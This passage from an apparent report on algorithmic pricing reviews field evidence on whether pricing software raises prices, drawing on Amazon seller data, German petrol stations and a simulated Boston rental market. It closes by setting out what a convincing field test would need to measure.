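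Field data can show whether prices are higher or more correlated where demand is steadier, but it is hard to tell whether steady demand is the reason, because products with steady demand may also have more sales, fewer sellers or more stable costs. Noise also affects some pricing algorithms differently from others, so a market with an unknown mixture of algorithms could show almost any relationship between noise and prices.

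### Amazon prices and product reviews

Hansen and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find the relationship by reanalysing price data for best-selling products on Amazon. Chen, Mislove and Wilson had collected the data by recording sellers' prices every 25 minutes for 12 weeks in late 2014 and six weeks in 2015. For each product, Hansen and colleagues selected the two highest-listed sellers that offered Prime, Amazon's fast-delivery service, so that shipping differences would not distort the comparison. They kept the 830 products for which both sellers' prices varied.

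The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1. Hansen and colleagues consider this consistent with their simulations, in which UCB sellers' prices were nearly unrelated at high noise and closely matched at low noise. They also calculated each product's relative price, the average price of its top two sellers minus the average price of its other sellers. The median was −$1.04, so the top two usually charged a little less than the rest.

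The researchers had no sales figures, so they used the variance in the number of new reviews per day as a proxy for demand noise, assuming that buyers leave reviews at a roughly constant rate. They then tested whether correlations and relative prices were higher for the quarter of products with the lowest review variance than for the other products.

| Measure | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test |
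|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the top two sellers' prices | p = 0.09 | p = 0.02 |
| Relative price of the top two sellers | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |

Both measures were higher for the products with the steadiest reviews. The difference in relative prices is significant on both tests. The difference in correlations is significant at the usual 5% level on only one test, and Hansen and colleagues do not describe it as significant.

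The researchers do not claim that their mechanism is the only possible explanation for the pattern, because they did not observe the sellers' algorithms, the demand for each product or the sellers' costs, and the products are not a random sample.

Review variance may also be a poor measure of demand noise. Suppose a product sells an average of 100 units a day and one buyer in a hundred leaves a review. The daily number of reviews has a variance of about 1.00 if the standard deviation of daily sales is 10, and about 1.08 if it is 30. Tripling the standard deviation of sales therefore raises the variance of reviews by only about 8%, whereas doubling average sales roughly doubles it. The products with the least variable review counts may therefore be the slowest sellers. The comparison would then mean the opposite, because a product with few sales per pricing period has a low signal-to-noise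 ratio. Hansen and colleagues do not mention adjusting for the average number of reviews.

Measuring relative prices in dollars creates a similar problem. A 5% discount is $1 on a $20 product and $5 on a $100 product. Since the top two sellers usually charge less than the others, cheap products tend to have higher relative prices even if the percentage discounts are the same.

Correlated prices could result from shared costs, because two sellers who buy from the same wholesaler are likely to change their prices together. Another possible cause is software that tracks rivals, which Hansen and colleagues checked. The median correlation was 0.54 for pairs in which Chen and co-authors had identified no seller with such software, 0.22 for pairs with one and 0.14 for pairs with two, so the software does not seem to explain the high correlations. Sellers not identified as using it may have used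 algorithms that ignore rivals, as the theory requires, but they may equally have set their prices by hand.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that pricing software raises prices, though it does not examine demand noise. The study covers petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

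German stations must report price changes in real time, so the researchers had a detailed price history for every station. But no public record shows which stations use pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. In a working-paper version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) measured how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 3,300 stations, or 30%, met this condition. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise a later version that also used responses to oil prices and local weather, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters.

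Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. They used this share because a brand's headquarters may help its stations buy new technology for reasons unrelated to any single station.

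In the 2021 version, margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, when both stations adopted pricing algorithms, compared with markets where neither did. Margins did not change when only one station adopted. Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, while an earlier draft by Assad and co-authors reported 28% for two-station markets. The direction of the effect is the same in every version, but its size is less certain. Of nearly 1,300 two-station markets in the 2021 version, only about 100 had two adopters by the end of the data.

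Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning not to compete. The data end in December 2018, so a market where both stations had adopted by mid-2017 has only about six months of data after the delay.

A year is short compared with the learning times in simulations. After the number of price changes jumped, stations averaged nine a day, or about 3,300 a year. The Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' main study needed about 400,000 periods or more to learn. The commercial programs must learn faster or start with more knowledge, and Clark and Ershov report that these programs first train on historical data.

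Once both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, each was more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This pattern is consistent with a reward-punishment strategy. A simple price-matching rule could produce the same response without any learning, but it would not explain why margins took a year to rise.

The study does not vary demand noise or compare stations by how predictable their sales are. It includes weather, but not as a measure of unpredictable demand. The German market is also a poor place to test whether noise hides price cuts, because each station can see its rivals' prices and does not have to infer them from its own sales. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, random demand did little to reduce collusion between firms that could see each other's outputs. The German results are compatible with learned punishment,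 but they do not test the mechanism that Hansen and colleagues propose for sellers that ignore their rivals.

Field studies since 2025 that relate algorithmic prices to demand variability are hard to find. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "substantial" and cites studies of the adoption of pricing software, the speed of repricing and price patterns on Amazon. None of these studies, as Lee describes them, compares markets with more and less predictable demand.

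### Simulated rents in Greater Boston

Baek and colleagues also connected theory to data by simulating line-fitting sellers in a model of the Boston-area rental market. They took 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households from US census microdata. They based the households' preferences, including how sensitivity to rent varies with income, on estimates by Calder-Wang and Kim (2024). They then adjusted the appeal of each rental so that the model reproduced observed market shares at observed rents.

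The model treats every rental as a separate seller with a cost that represents the value of keeping the apartment free for a later tenant. Baek and colleagues chose these costs so that the observed rents would exactly equal the Nash prices. The middle half of the resulting costs are between 82% and 88% of the rent. Because the model assumes that the observed rents are competitive, the simulation can show what would happen if sellers started using this pricing method, but not whether Boston rents are already above the competitive level. For most rentals, the joint-monopoly rent is about 24% to 26% above the Nash rent.

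In the main experiment, sellers charged random rents for 50 periods, then followed the estimate-then-optimize routine for the next 450, fitting a logit curve instead of a straight line. The average rent during the first 50 periods ranged from 80% to 130% of the Nash rent.

The median final rent was above the Nash level for most of this range. When sellers explored around similar multiples of their Nash rents, final rents stayed near Nash if exploration was centred on Nash and rose towards the monopoly benchmark as the centre moved away in either direction. This pattern was weaker when exploration rents differed more between sellers or when each seller's own rents had more random variation. In a separate experiment with exploration 20% above or below Nash, most of the increase in rents came within 50 periods of the sellers starting to use their fitted curves. That is about a year if sellers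 reset rents weekly and just over four years if monthly.

Exploration below the Nash level had an especially strong effect, but some of those cases are unrealistic. At 80% of the Nash rent, most sellers would charge less than their cost. A landlord might do this briefly to fill a building, but probably not for 50 periods. The increases after exploration above the Nash level are more plausible, though less steep.

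The simulation also contains no demand noise, because rents determine market shares exactly. In practice, a landlord might sign an average of only five leases per period. If tenants arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 45% of that average. In the calibrated market, a 1% rent increase reduces demand for a typical rental by between 5.5% and 8%. The earlier formula for the error in a fitted slope implies that a landlord who varied the rent by 2% for 50 periods would typically misjudge this response by about 3.2 percentage points, roughly half its true size. Varying the rent by 10% would reduce the error to about 0.6 points. Noise could therefore strongly affect the first rents that landlords set after small experiments, and the Boston simulation does not show whether those rents would still move together.

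### What a field test would have to measure

A convincing test would need each seller's sales in every pricing period as well as its prices. Researchers could then estimate how much sales vary for reasons other than prices and foreseeable events. They would also need to know how much of this variation rivals share, because shocks that hit all sellers equally do not separate matched UCB sellers. Cost data would let them estimate the Nash and joint-monopoly prices instead of comparing one group of sellers with another.

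Researchers would also have to know which software the sellers use. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out whether competing stations use the same program. To help test the effect of noise, the census should also record whether each program uses rivals' prices and whether it combines data from several sellers. Clark and Ershov mention more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in which plaintiffs claim that its apartment-pricing software let owners coordinate on higher rents. If a program coordinates its users directly, their prices can move together at any noise level.

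The hardest requirement to meet is a change in noise that leaves everything else the same. An online marketplace could come close by randomly assigning some products to hourly pricing and others to daily pricing. Daily sales totals are usually less noisy, relative to their average, than hourly ones, while the customers and costs stay the same. If sellers use UCB, prices should be higher under daily pricing, but they should differ little if sellers fit demand curves to plenty of data. Daily pricing also slows reactions to rivals, so the comparison would be clearest among sellers whose software ignores rivals' prices.

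The marketplace would need to record prices from the day the software starts to capture the sellers' early experiments. It could also make one seller cut its price temporarily to check whether rivals retaliate. Judging by the delay in Germany, the experiment would have to run for well over a year.
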